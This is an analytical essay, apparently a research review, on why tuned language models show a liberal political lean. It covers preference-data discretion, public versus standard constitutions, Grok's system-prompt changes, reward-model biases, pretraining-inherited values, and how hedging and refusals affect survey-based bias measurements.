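When one principle favours response A and another favours response B, somebody has to decide which principle matters more. Buyl and colleagues call the freedom to make that decision "alignment discretion". They measured it in two datasets of human comparisons: the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which researchers at Peking University built. Their principles were 21 statements that other researchers had written to start a public consultation on rules for AI.

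For each pair of responses, GPT-4o judged which one fitted each principle better, or whether neither did. The researchers sorted the pairs into three types. In consensus pairs, at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other. In conflict pairs, different principles favoured different responses. In indifference pairs, no principle favoured either response.

Conflicts made up roughly 15 to 20% of the pairs. For any two conflicting principles, c and c′, the researchers calculated

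supremacy of c over c′ = share of their conflicts in which the annotator sided with c

They combined these shares into one priority score per principle, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games. In HH-RLHF, annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and the protection of free speech ranked near the bottom, though no principle took priority every time.

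The ranking of the principles matters politically because disputes about offensive speech often set free speech against the avoidance of racism. Two annotators could accept the same list but rank these two principles differently, and so train models with different political leans. The low rank of free speech is only weak evidence of a liberal standpoint, because this part of HH-RLHF was about avoiding harm, which favoured principles against harm over principles of openness.

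Annotators also chose against a consensus in 28.9% of the relevant pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues' term for these choices, "arbitrary", is too strong because the 21 principles weren't the instructions for either dataset, and GPT-4o did all the interpreting. The 28.9% therefore measures how often annotators' choices departed from GPT-4o's reading of those principles, not how often they ignored their own guidelines. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but only because the test compared GPT-4o with itself.

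AI judges have discretion too. The researchers compared each model's ranking of the principles with the annotators' ranking and counted the share of pairs of principles in the opposite order. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50% of pairs:

| Judge | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

An AI judge that applies a constitution may weigh its principles differently from people. On HH-RLHF, the three models' rankings were broadly similar, with support for democracy, human rights and non-Western views mostly near the top. The models come from three different companies, so their shared priorities probably don't come from any one company's document. Similar training text is one possible explanation. If that is the cause, a constitution's effect depends partly on values the judging model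 already had, and replacing the constitution may change less than its writers expect.

### A public constitution against Anthropic's own

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experimental test of this in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They trained one model on a constitution written with public input and another on the "Standard" constitution, which Anthropic was using for its Claude models at the time. The two models differed only in their constitutions and had the same pre-training data, human comparisons for helpfulness, prompts, number of training steps and random seeds.

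For the public version, the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. The participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, casting 38,252 votes in all. After the researchers had removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained. An algorithm divided the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and each statement s then received a consensus score:

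consensus(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Multiplying the two shares penalises statements that divide the groups. If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agree, the score is 0.57. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the Standard constitution. That put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it.

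About half of the concepts appeared in both constitutions. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also contained more instructions on what the model should do than on what it should avoid.

On OpinionQA, the two models did not measurably differ in which ideological groups they matched better or worse. But the Public model scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower with every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to refusals. The Public model more often declined to answer and wrote that it preferred not to give subjective opinions, probably because of its principles on impartiality.

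The score fell roughly equally for all groups, as it should if the model avoids committing to an opinion, so the result fits the prediction for neutrality rules well. Refusals may not explain the fall, however, because the original OpinionQA score leaves them out. They could lower the score only if Huang and colleagues' version counted them, or if the model's tendency to refuse also changed how it divided its probability among the remaining options.

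On questions of fact, the emphasis on objectivity seems to have had the opposite effect. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained at length why scientists accept that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. The researchers designed this prompt and others to bring out differences between the models, so the example doesn't show how common the pattern is.

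The new constitution affected behaviour beyond refusals. On BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the Public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions. Yet its survey answers did not move closer to those of liberals relative to those of conservatives. This is some evidence against the idea that training a model to avoid prejudice must also make its survey answers more liberal.

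The experiment still provides little evidence about the original liberal shift. The consensus score excluded almost every rule the two groups disagreed on, so the researchers never tested a partisan principle. Both constitutions also contained rules against harm, and both models learned from the same human comparisons, so either source could have given the models a shared lean. To measure what a constitution adds, the researchers would need to give the same survey to a third model with the same training but no constitution.

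It is also unclear how closely the models followed their constitutions, and a principle can't change a model's opinions if training didn't teach the model to follow it. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of adherence, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle.

### Grok under its old system prompts

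Rules with a clearer political slant produced a much larger change in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. The reporters recreated earlier versions of Grok by using its API and supplying the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the results.

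By 11 July, the updated prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social subjects such as abortion and discrimination. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers have become more conservative overall since May.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics when it had the 16 May prompt, but with the 6 July prompt it replied that the data associated the left with more violent incidents. So the new prompt made Grok take a position and also moved its answer to the right.

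The instructions behind this change didn't name a party. According to Political Wire's *Musk’s AI Model Updated to Be More ‘Politically Incorrect’* (2025), which cites The Verge, the July update told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. In the same week, Fortune (2025) reported an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

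This is the best evidence that a rule can change a model's political leaning without stating a political position. The change may not have been entirely unintended, since "politically incorrect" has strong conservative associations in the United States and Musk had publicly promised to correct answers he disliked. A prompt can also dictate an opinion directly. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's admission that an unauthorised edit in May 2025 had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

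If the Times reporters used the same underlying model throughout, only the prompt differed, so their design gives strong evidence that the prompt changes caused the differences in answers. It can't show which line of a prompt had the effect, because xAI changed several at once. The recreated versions also may not match what users saw at the time, because xAI may have updated the model as well.

The reporters also tested a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial prompt. According to The Decoder, its answers were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The rightward lean therefore came from the prompt, not from Grok's training. Training may explain why the prompt had less effect on social subjects. If post-training had taught Grok rules about respect and discrimination, a short prompt would be least able to change its answers on those subjects. However,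 left-leaning training text would have the same effect, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The developers' own tests of political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both published evaluations of political bias in 2025, but neither measures lean in the way that OpinionQA does.

OpenAI's stated aim was that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, a press article on the company's evaluation, objects that OpenAI never defines bias. The tests instead check whether ChatGPT talks as if it had political opinions of its own, amplifies a user's emotional political language, or covers contested topics one-sidedly. A model can do well on the first of these by never giving an opinion, but such non-commitment leaves open which side it would choose in a survey that requires an answer.

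Anthropic measured how evenly models respond to political requests from different sides. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* gives scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tokenfeed, a news-summary site, reports 95% and 96% for Claude's 2026 models.

A model can also score high on this test and still lean politically. It could write equally good essays for and against gun control, yet choose the liberal option on every opinion survey question. Conversely, a model with balanced survey answers might help one side's supporters more readily than the other's.

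The scores also don't isolate the effect of the written rules. Anthropic uses both system prompts and training that rewards neutral answers, so a Claude score reflects both. Gemini and Claude differ in base model, data and training as well as in their developers' rules. A useful test would compare one model before and after a change in the rule, with and without the system prompt, on both ordinary survey questions and requests for help.

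### The claim that developers chose a liberal standpoint

Some critics see the liberal lean as a choice. The statistician Bob Carpenter argues in *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory* (2023) that "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" sound objective but require subjective judgements. In his view, OpenAI "either implicitly or explicitly" adopted the standpoint of a West-coast American liberal, and could just as easily have chosen one from the American right.

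The first half of the argument is persuasive. To write a guideline on harm, somebody has to decide what counts as harmful, and people disagree about that partly along political lines. Grok's prompts also show that a company can deliberately move its chatbot to the right. xAI now advertises the result, promoting Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" chatbot (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*).

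Carpenter offers much less evidence that OpenAI made such a choice. In the comments below his post, he reports that ChatGPT told him a joke about a man when he asked, but refused to tell one about a woman because it could be offensive. This anecdote comes from only two chats, and an unevenly applied rule against offensive content would explain it as well as a liberal standpoint would. One reader questioned how he had identified ChatGPT's ideology at all. This reader had given ChatGPT a question from the Political Compass Test, and it refused to pick an answer, calling the issue a matter of perspective and values.

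OpenAI's published rules, like Anthropic's, call for objectivity and not for a liberal standpoint, which is an obvious objection to Carpenter. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* reports that OpenAI has long maintained that any political biases are "bugs, not features". It also reports that the company dropped the phrase "politically unbiased" from a policy document, though a spokesperson said objectivity remained central.

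This reply counts against the claim of an explicit choice only as far as the published rules go. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec doesn't include every internal policy distinction and that its models don't yet fully follow it. Anthropic's constitution refers to more specific guidelines. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticises the company for describing these guidelines only briefly and abstractly, and for not explaining much about how it uses the constitution in Claude's training.

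The dates also weaken the reply. OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024, after Santurkar and colleagues had found the liberal shift in its older models. The rules that could have affected those models are the instructions to annotators and the standards behind OpenAI's screening test. Either could have introduced a liberal standpoint without anyone at the company deciding to adopt one, which is consistent with Carpenter's word "implicitly".

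## Political leanings inside reward models

A reward model can favour one side of a political issue even if neither the annotators nor the developer wanted it to. It learns from comparisons that are mostly about other subjects and generalises from them to score political answers. It can predict annotators' everyday choices well and still give liberal statements higher scores than conservative ones.

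Political leanings in reward models can explain the liberal shift only if reward models score liberal opinions higher and preference optimisation passes that lean on to the assistant. The lean must also have a source other than the annotators' opinions or the developer's rules. Otherwise the reward model is only transmitting their effect.

### What a small reward gap can do

Suppose a reward model scores a liberal answer 0.2 higher than an equally good conservative one. Under the standard formula for annotators' choices, this gap predicts that annotators would pick the liberal answer 55% of the time, which a developer could easily miss. At the optimum of preference optimisation, the gap multiplies the odds of the liberal answer by

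exp(0.2 / β) = exp(0.2 / 0.1) = e² ≈ 7.4

when β is 0.1. A reference model that is evenly split between the two answers therefore becomes a tuned model that splits 88 to 12. With β at 1 the split would be only 55 to 45, and with β at 0.05 it would be 98 to 2, so the size of a reward gap means little until we know β.

If good and bad answers are equally common on both sides, the quality factors cancel at the optimum, so differences in quality don't weaken the effect. The liberal side as a whole still gains odds of 7.4.

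Real training may stop well short of this. Bhatia and colleagues found that PPO hardly changed some models' stances even when the comparisons always favoured one side. Some methods are also less sensitive to score differences. Suppose a developer takes one liberal and one conservative answer to each question and keeps the higher-scoring one for SFT. If the quality scores follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the developer keeps the liberal answer only 56% of the time.

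### Scores for paired political statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) were the first to report a political lean in open reward models, in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning statement calls for less regulation to promote innovation and growth.

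The researchers scored every statement with three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data. One came from the RAFT project, one came from OpenAssistant, and the third was UltraRM-13b. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was larger in the larger models, but the models also differed in their training data and methods, so this isn't good evidence that size caused the difference.

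The lean in the scores could partly reflect how GPT-3.5 wrote the statements. In the published samples, the left-leaning statements often describe a benefit, such as jobs from clean energy or financial security from a basic income, while the right-leaning ones often criticise a policy, for instance by saying that subsidies waste taxpayers' money or that a basic income discourages work. A reward model that had learned to prefer a constructive tone would score the left-leaning statements higher even if it didn't favour left-wing policies. Fulay and colleagues report that they told GPT-3.5 to keep each pair similar in style and length, but the prompt in their appendix doesn't include this instruction.

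### Reward models that trained only on facts

Ordinary preference data mix many goals, so Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They started from base models of three sizes in the Pythia family (160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) and used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, which has questions that tempt models into repeating popular errors
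- FEVER, which has claims about people, films and other subjects, taken from Wikipedia
- SciQ, which has school science questions
- a new set of 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean usually grew with model size. This comparison is fairer because the models come from one family and were trained on the same data.

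This is the best evidence that a reward model can acquire a political lean that its trainers didn't intend. No annotator in these experiments chose between political opinions, and no guideline required respect or harmlessness. But the training data could still have had a political lean in less obvious ways.

Explicit political content in the training data may explain the lean. Using a keyword search and manual checks, the researchers found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. SciQ, for instance, had 35 examples about climate change, including a question whose correct answer gives human actions as the cause of recent global warming. The researchers removed this content before training, but the lean still appeared, so it is an unlikely cause unless the search missed a lot.

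The lean could also come from wording. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more words like "not", a reward model could learn to penalise the word and so penalise the right. To test this, the researchers used the same data to train a much simpler model that looked only at sequences of up to three words. If word patterns were the cause, this model should have shown a similar lean. It did for the GPT-4 and Gemini facts, but the other three datasets showed no clear relationship. The test works well for word patterns but couldn't detect a subtler resemblance in tone.

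Fulay and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they suggest that models may learn during pre-training how politicised some subjects are. The accuracy of the statements could also matter, since the left-leaning statement on climate change is often closer to what most scientists believe.

The results by topic only partly support that idea. The researchers fitted a regression that estimates how a statement's score depends on the reward model, the topic and the statement's side. Adding its coefficients gives the average score of left-leaning statements minus that of right-leaning ones:

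| Topic | Models trained on preference data | Models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | +1.37 | +0.07 |
| Animal rights | +1.36 | +0.01 |
| Renewable energy | +0.86 | +0.11 |
| Labour unions | +0.67 | +0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | +0.54 | +0.12 |
| Death penalty | +0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | +0.35 | +0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The two columns may use different scales, so scores can only be safely compared within a column. Among the models trained on facts, the lean was strongest on labour unions, where the two sides disagree more about values than about facts. It was much weaker on climate change and reversed on the death penalty.

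The models trained on preference data leaned furthest left on the environment and animals, and slightly right on taxation. If annotators had simply preferred liberal politics, the models would probably have leaned left on taxation too. Rules against prejudice don't explain this pattern well either. They should have had their largest effect on subjects such as immigration and LGBTQ+ rights, but the gap on both was below the average of 0.67 for the 15 topics with published estimates.

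### Reward models on OpinionQA

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on opinion polls and got what looks almost like the opposite result. The models' opinions were closest to those of people in the American South and people with little formal education. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 well, but matched some religious groups and people with strong political views on either side poorly. This profile is closer to the one Santurkar and colleagues found for base models than to the one they found for OpenAI's tuned models.

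A reward model can't answer a survey question, because it only returns a score for a text. Elle therefore gave each model a question, its list of options and one option as the answer, recorded the score, and repeated this for every option except the refusal. A softmax function then turned the scores into an opinion distribution:

P(option i) = exp(r_i) / [exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_N)]

The method then follows OpinionQA, using the Wasserstein distance to compare the model's answer distribution with each group's. The comparison covered 493 questions with ordered options.

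The softmax step is the likely source of the unexpected profile. The formula gives the same distribution as the optimum of preference optimisation when the reference model is evenly split and β is 1. With β at 0.1, the tuned model's distribution would be much more concentrated, and that can change which group it matches best. Take again the invented question on which 70% of liberals and 50% of conservatives agree, and a reward model that scores "agree" 0.2 higher than "disagree":

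| β | Agree / disagree | Score with liberals | Score with conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in Elle's method) | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

This method makes the reward model look conservative, even though the model favours the answer more popular with liberals. An assistant trained on the same scores with a β of 0.1 would look liberal.

If the scores for a question's options are usually close together, the softmax makes the distributions nearly even. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with base models that near-even answers best match low-income people and moderates. This explanation also fits Elle's finding that the match depends more on the reward model than on the group, because some reward models can spread their scores more widely than others.

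The order of the groups was more consistent. The average rank correlation between reward models was 0.67 over all groups, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.91 for income, but only 0.42 for education and 0.45 for region. The reward models therefore agreed less than they did overall on education and region, the traits behind the headline finding about Southern and less educated people.

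Elle argues that this order matters more than the size of the scores, because reward models that rank responses the same way would produce the same tuned model. Under the standard objective, however, reward models with the same ranking can produce different tuned models. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, a score gap of 0.2 changes the split to 88 to 12, while a gap of 0.5 changes it to more than 99 to 1.

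The two studies, which both tested UltraRM-13b, don't necessarily conflict. Fulay and colleagues tested which of two statements gets the higher score, while Elle tested how closely a set of scores matches the split in a group's answers. A reward model can score liberal statements slightly higher and still produce near-even distributions that match less partisan groups. A simpler and better way to settle the matter would be to find the highest-scoring option on each of the 493 questions and check whether it is more popular with liberals or with conservatives.

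### Values that come from the starting model

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model, making it return a score instead of the next token, and training it on comparisons of responses. Whatever the language model learned before this training can affect the scores.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such effects in ten leading reward models built from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of "agency" words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), with those of "communion" words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). Both sets came from a list that psychologists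 use.

The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect values. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standards. It also appeared between a Gemma and a Llama reward model that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

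The researchers found the same split in the language models themselves. Llama gave agency words relatively high probabilities and Gemma did the same for communion words, both in the tuned versions and in the base versions. They also worked out what reward would turn one model into the other. The formula for the optimum, solved for the reward, gives

r(y) = β × ln[π₂(y) / π₁(y)] + constant

where π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama. Rare tokens can have huge ratios that don't matter in practice, so the researchers weighted each log ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" came first out of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model of various sizes.

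Christian and colleagues tested whether more preference data would remove the gap by training their own reward models from small tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, with the same settings and data for both. On 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 steps and then persisted. On samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, Unified Feedback, larger samples left a smaller gap, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to mitigate it. The source of the comparisons had little effect.

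Reward models that started from Qwen still differed from both Gemma and Llama ones after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's two reward models, one started from Gemma and the other from Llama, showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method deliberately preserves the starting model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

These experiments show convincingly that a reward model's scores depend on its starting model, but they don't show that pre-training gives reward models a liberal lean, because agency and communion aren't political positions. A second list of words covered moral themes that psychologists do connect with politics. For questions about the best things, Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma ones did, while Gemma ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Researchers usually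 associate fairness and care with liberals and the other three with conservatives, so each family favored some themes from both sides.

In a different experiment, written rules didn't override the starting model either. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B rank responses by how well they followed Claude's constitution. They then fitted each model's rankings with a simple reward model that adds up weighted scores for separate behaviours. The constitution discourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, but the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Each model wrote and scored its own responses, so the comparison is less tightly controlled than Christian and colleagues' training runs.

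The reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained from Pythia are stronger evidence for a political lean from pre-training, since they were not trained on human preferences. Some base models also lean left when they write text. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that base models' policy recommendations for the United States contained mostly left-leaning viewpoints, though the lean was generally weaker than in conversational models. GPT-4o mini classified the viewpoints, so its own lean could have affected the result.

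If this is right, the reward model amplifies a lean that the base model already has. Developers often start the reward model and the assistant from related models, so both can contribute the same lean to the trained assistant. If the reference model gives the liberal answer 60% of the time, training with a reward gap of 0.2 in favor of that answer and a β of 0.1 would raise this to 92%. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it keeps the assistant close to a reference model that already leans the same way.

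### Whether the assistant follows the reward model

The clearest evidence that political rewards change an assistant comes from the same experiment by Gaebler and colleagues. Their constitution-based reward had separate weights for arguing liberal and conservative positions. They raised the conservative weight in steps, lowered the liberal one by the same amount, and kept all other weights fixed. For each training question, they used the highest-scoring response from a fixed pool as an SFT example. The questions came from a set of 2,000 on 25 American political topics.

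As the conservative weight rose, all three models gave more conservative responses, according to an AI judge, including on political topics left out of training. Each model's range was about as wide as the spread among the existing open and closed models in the comparison, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that spread. Because only the reward changed between training runs, this is strong evidence that a political lean in the reward is enough to produce one in the assistant.

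But the researchers chose the reward gaps and made some of them large, and every prompt in the political training set was about politics. They also used selection and SFT instead of PPO, so the results don't show how much of the lean would carry over with PPO.

They also tested whether rewards unrelated to politics could have a political effect. Increasing the weight on helpfulness shifted some models towards more liberal responses, most clearly Gemma under a strong conservative weighting. The more helpful responses in the pool may also have been more liberal, or the larger helpfulness weight may simply have left the conservative weight with less influence over which response is chosen.

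Another experiment in the same paper trained ordinary reward models on biased data. The task was to recommend one of two occupations, one mostly held by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers flipped a growing share of the preference labels towards the stereotypical recommendation. Models trained with the resulting rewards made more stereotypical recommendations for jobs, and for films, which the training hadn't covered. The bias was about gender rather than politics, but the experiment shows that bias in the preference labels can pass through a standard reward model and spread to a related subject.

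Outside such experiments, an assistant doesn't always adopt its reward model's preferences. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) studied the open assistant Starling and the open reward model used in its PPO training. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and used the reward model to score 181 countries as answers to each.

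The reward model's preferences closely followed American opinion. For countries that also appear in Gallup polls of Americans, its ranking correlated at 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll. On average, it rated 99.4% of other countries below the United States.

The researchers next ranked the countries by how predictable each answer was to the assistant. This ranking correlated poorly with the reward model's. It was much closer to the rankings from Mistral, Starling's base model, and from other assistants built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts included few or no questions of this kind, so the reward model's preferences about countries never affected the assistant.

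That explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one reward model and one assistant, both released models that the researchers hadn't trained themselves. The measure is also crude, because a sentence's predictability depends partly on how common the country's name is, which could hide a small change in preference. By the formula for the optimum, the reward model should affect how much each answer's log-probability changes during PPO, not its final level. Starling's PPO training began from the SFT model OpenChat 3.5, so a more sensitive test would subtract OpenChat's log-probabilities from Starling's and compare the differences with the reward scores.

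The results for Starling and for the politically weighted rewards are compatible if the transfer of political lean depends on the training prompts. A reward model's lean affects training when the responses it scores differ politically. Gaebler and colleagues found that training on some political topics also changed answers on others, which suggests that the prompts needn't cover every issue in a survey. Political prompts may be a small minority in commercial training, as they seem to have been for InstructGPT.

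Of the OpenAI models in the original survey, only text-davinci-003 was trained with PPO, so a political lean in the reward model could have contributed only to the last step, from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. That step was a little under half of the total change.

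## Rewards for hedging and refusing

Rewarding replies that avoid taking a side can change a model's survey answers without favouring either side of an issue. Developers have reasons to want such replies, since a chatbot that calls abortion right or wrong will annoy many users. Santurkar and colleagues note that developers encourage tuned models not to take a stance on contentious issues. If post-training rewards this, a tuned model should answer fewer survey questions than its base model, or choose middle answers more often.

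### Four ways of not committing

People often use the word "hedging" for at least four behaviours, which affect surveys differently. The examples below are possible replies to a question about whether stricter gun laws would be good or bad for society.

| Behaviour | Example | Effect in OpinionQA | Effect in a test of written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty about facts | "I'm not certain, but I think gun deaths fell last year" | None, because the model only picks a letter | The answer usually still counts |
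| Presenting several sides | "Supporters argue that..., while opponents say that..." | No option matches it | Neutral or invalid |
| Choosing a middle option | "Neither good nor bad" | A position halfway between the others | Neutral |
| Refusing | "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" | Left out of the score | Missing, or the midpoint of the scale |

A model can take a side or present both sides whether or not it is sure of the facts. Evidence that training rewards expressing uncertainty therefore doesn't show that it rewards presenting both sides, or vice versa.

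OpinionQA uses only the probabilities of the option letters, so a model that would normally start its answer with "As an AI" still gets an opinion distribution, even if the letters have little probability. This probably had little effect on the results for the tuned models in the original survey, because those models assigned the letters a high total probability.

### How OpinionQA scores "neither"

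Suppose a question has the options "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad". Santurkar and colleagues place these at 1, 2 and 1.5. A model that always answers "neither" is 0.5 away from everybody who picks one of the ends and 0 away from everybody who also picks "neither". The largest possible distance is 1, so if m is the share of a group that picks "neither",

score = 1 − 0.5 × (1 − m) = 0.5 + 0.5m

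The group's split between "very good" and "very bad" doesn't affect the score. If 10% of a group picks "neither", the model scores 0.55 whether everyone else says "very good" or "very bad".

OpinionQA also scores neutral answers differently from evenly divided ones. If half of a group says "very good" and half says "very bad", a model with the same split scores 1, but a model that always says "neither" scores 0.5.

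On longer answer scales, the middle option is closer to mild answers than to strong ones, so a general move towards neutral options should bring a model closer to people with mild views, who are probably often moderates. But text-davinci-003 matched liberals better than moderates, so neutral answers alone don't explain its opinions well.

### How refusals select the questions that count

Tests of written answers often drop refusals before they calculate a model's lean. Suppose a model would give the liberal answer to 50 questions and the conservative answer to another 50 if it had to answer them all. It refuses 10 of the first 50 and 40 of the second 50. Its apparent lean then depends on how the researchers treat the refusals:

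| Treatment of refusals | Liberal share |
|---|---|
| Make the model answer every question | 50 of 100, or 50% |
| Drop the refusals | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| Count each refusal as half liberal | 65 of 100, or 65% |

More generally, if r_L is the refusal rate on questions where the model would give the liberal answer and r_C is the rate where it would give the conservative one, then

liberal-to-conservative odds among answers = odds among all questions × (1 − r_L) / (1 − r_C)

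In this example the factor is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the two refusal rates are equal, the factor is 1, so refusals create no lean however common they are. Rare refusals can create only a small lean. If the model refuses only 2 of the 100 questions, both on the conservative side, the liberal share rises from 50% to 51%.

OpinionQA doesn't lose questions in this way, because it drops only the refusal option and keeps the question.

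### Rewards for expressing uncertainty

Reward models tend to penalise expressions of uncertainty about facts, and researchers have more evidence about this than about other kinds of hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant on questions about capital cities, each paired with the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty scored 0.82, and those expressing uncertainty, such as "I think it's", scored −1.86. By the standard formula for converting scores into preferences, the gap of 5.89 between plain and uncertain openings predicts that annotators would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

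The preference against hedging was much weaker in the reward model's training data than in the reward model itself. Across the four datasets, expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. The reward model may have magnified a slight preference, or annotators may dislike hedging most when a question has a short, definite answer. One of the datasets was synthetic, so not all the comparisons reflect human judgement.

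Zhou and colleagues also prompted OpenAI's models to say how certain they were. The base model davinci and text-davinci-002 expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while text-davinci-003, which had gone through PPO, expressed certainty more often. This is consistent with preference optimisation penalising expressions of uncertainty, although text-davinci-003 may also have had different SFT data.

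*One Bias After Another* (2026) has a cleaner test, because its answers differ only in whether they include a hedge. Ideally, a reward model would score a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. But all the reward models in the study scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer included a hedge, their accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

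Recent assistants behave much as we would expect from these rewards. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

These results count against the idea that post-training rewards hedging in general, but they are weak evidence about political questions. A reward model that gives a lower score to "I'm not sure" before the name of a capital could still give a high score to a balanced answer about abortion. The penalty also doesn't explain why tuned models put so much probability on one survey option, because an answer that is only a letter contains no hedge to penalise.

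### Rewards for balance and refusal

There is less evidence on neutral answers. Elle tested the seven open reward models on BBQ, the test of stereotypes, as well as on OpinionQA. One BBQ question describes a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing, and asks who probably planted the bomb. The options include "unknown", which is correct unless the question adds more information.

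Two of OpenAssistant's reward models, both built on Pythia, tended to favour "unknown". A third, built on DeBERTa, leaned towards the stereotyped answer, and another model, Beaver, never gave "unknown" the highest score. So these older models, at least, did not consistently reward declining to answer. Because "unknown" is often correct, a reward model that favours it may have learned to reward accuracy rather than caution. Elle's test on OpinionQA was closer to the subject, but it left out the refusal option.

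People seem to accept balanced political answers fairly readily. In a large user study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that moving from one-sided to balanced responses lowered approval by less than 10%. So whether annotators would reward balance depends on how politically mixed they are.

Suppose 70% of people approve of an answer that takes their side, 30% approve of one that takes the other side, and 63% of each side approve of a balanced answer. With equal numbers of liberal and conservative annotators, the balanced answer gets 63% approval and the liberal answer gets 50%. The liberal answer gets more approval than the balanced one only if more than about 83% of the annotators are liberal. Training on ratings from a mixed pool could therefore make a model's answers balanced even if no rule requires it, though ratings from a very lopsided pool could make them favor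 the majority's side.

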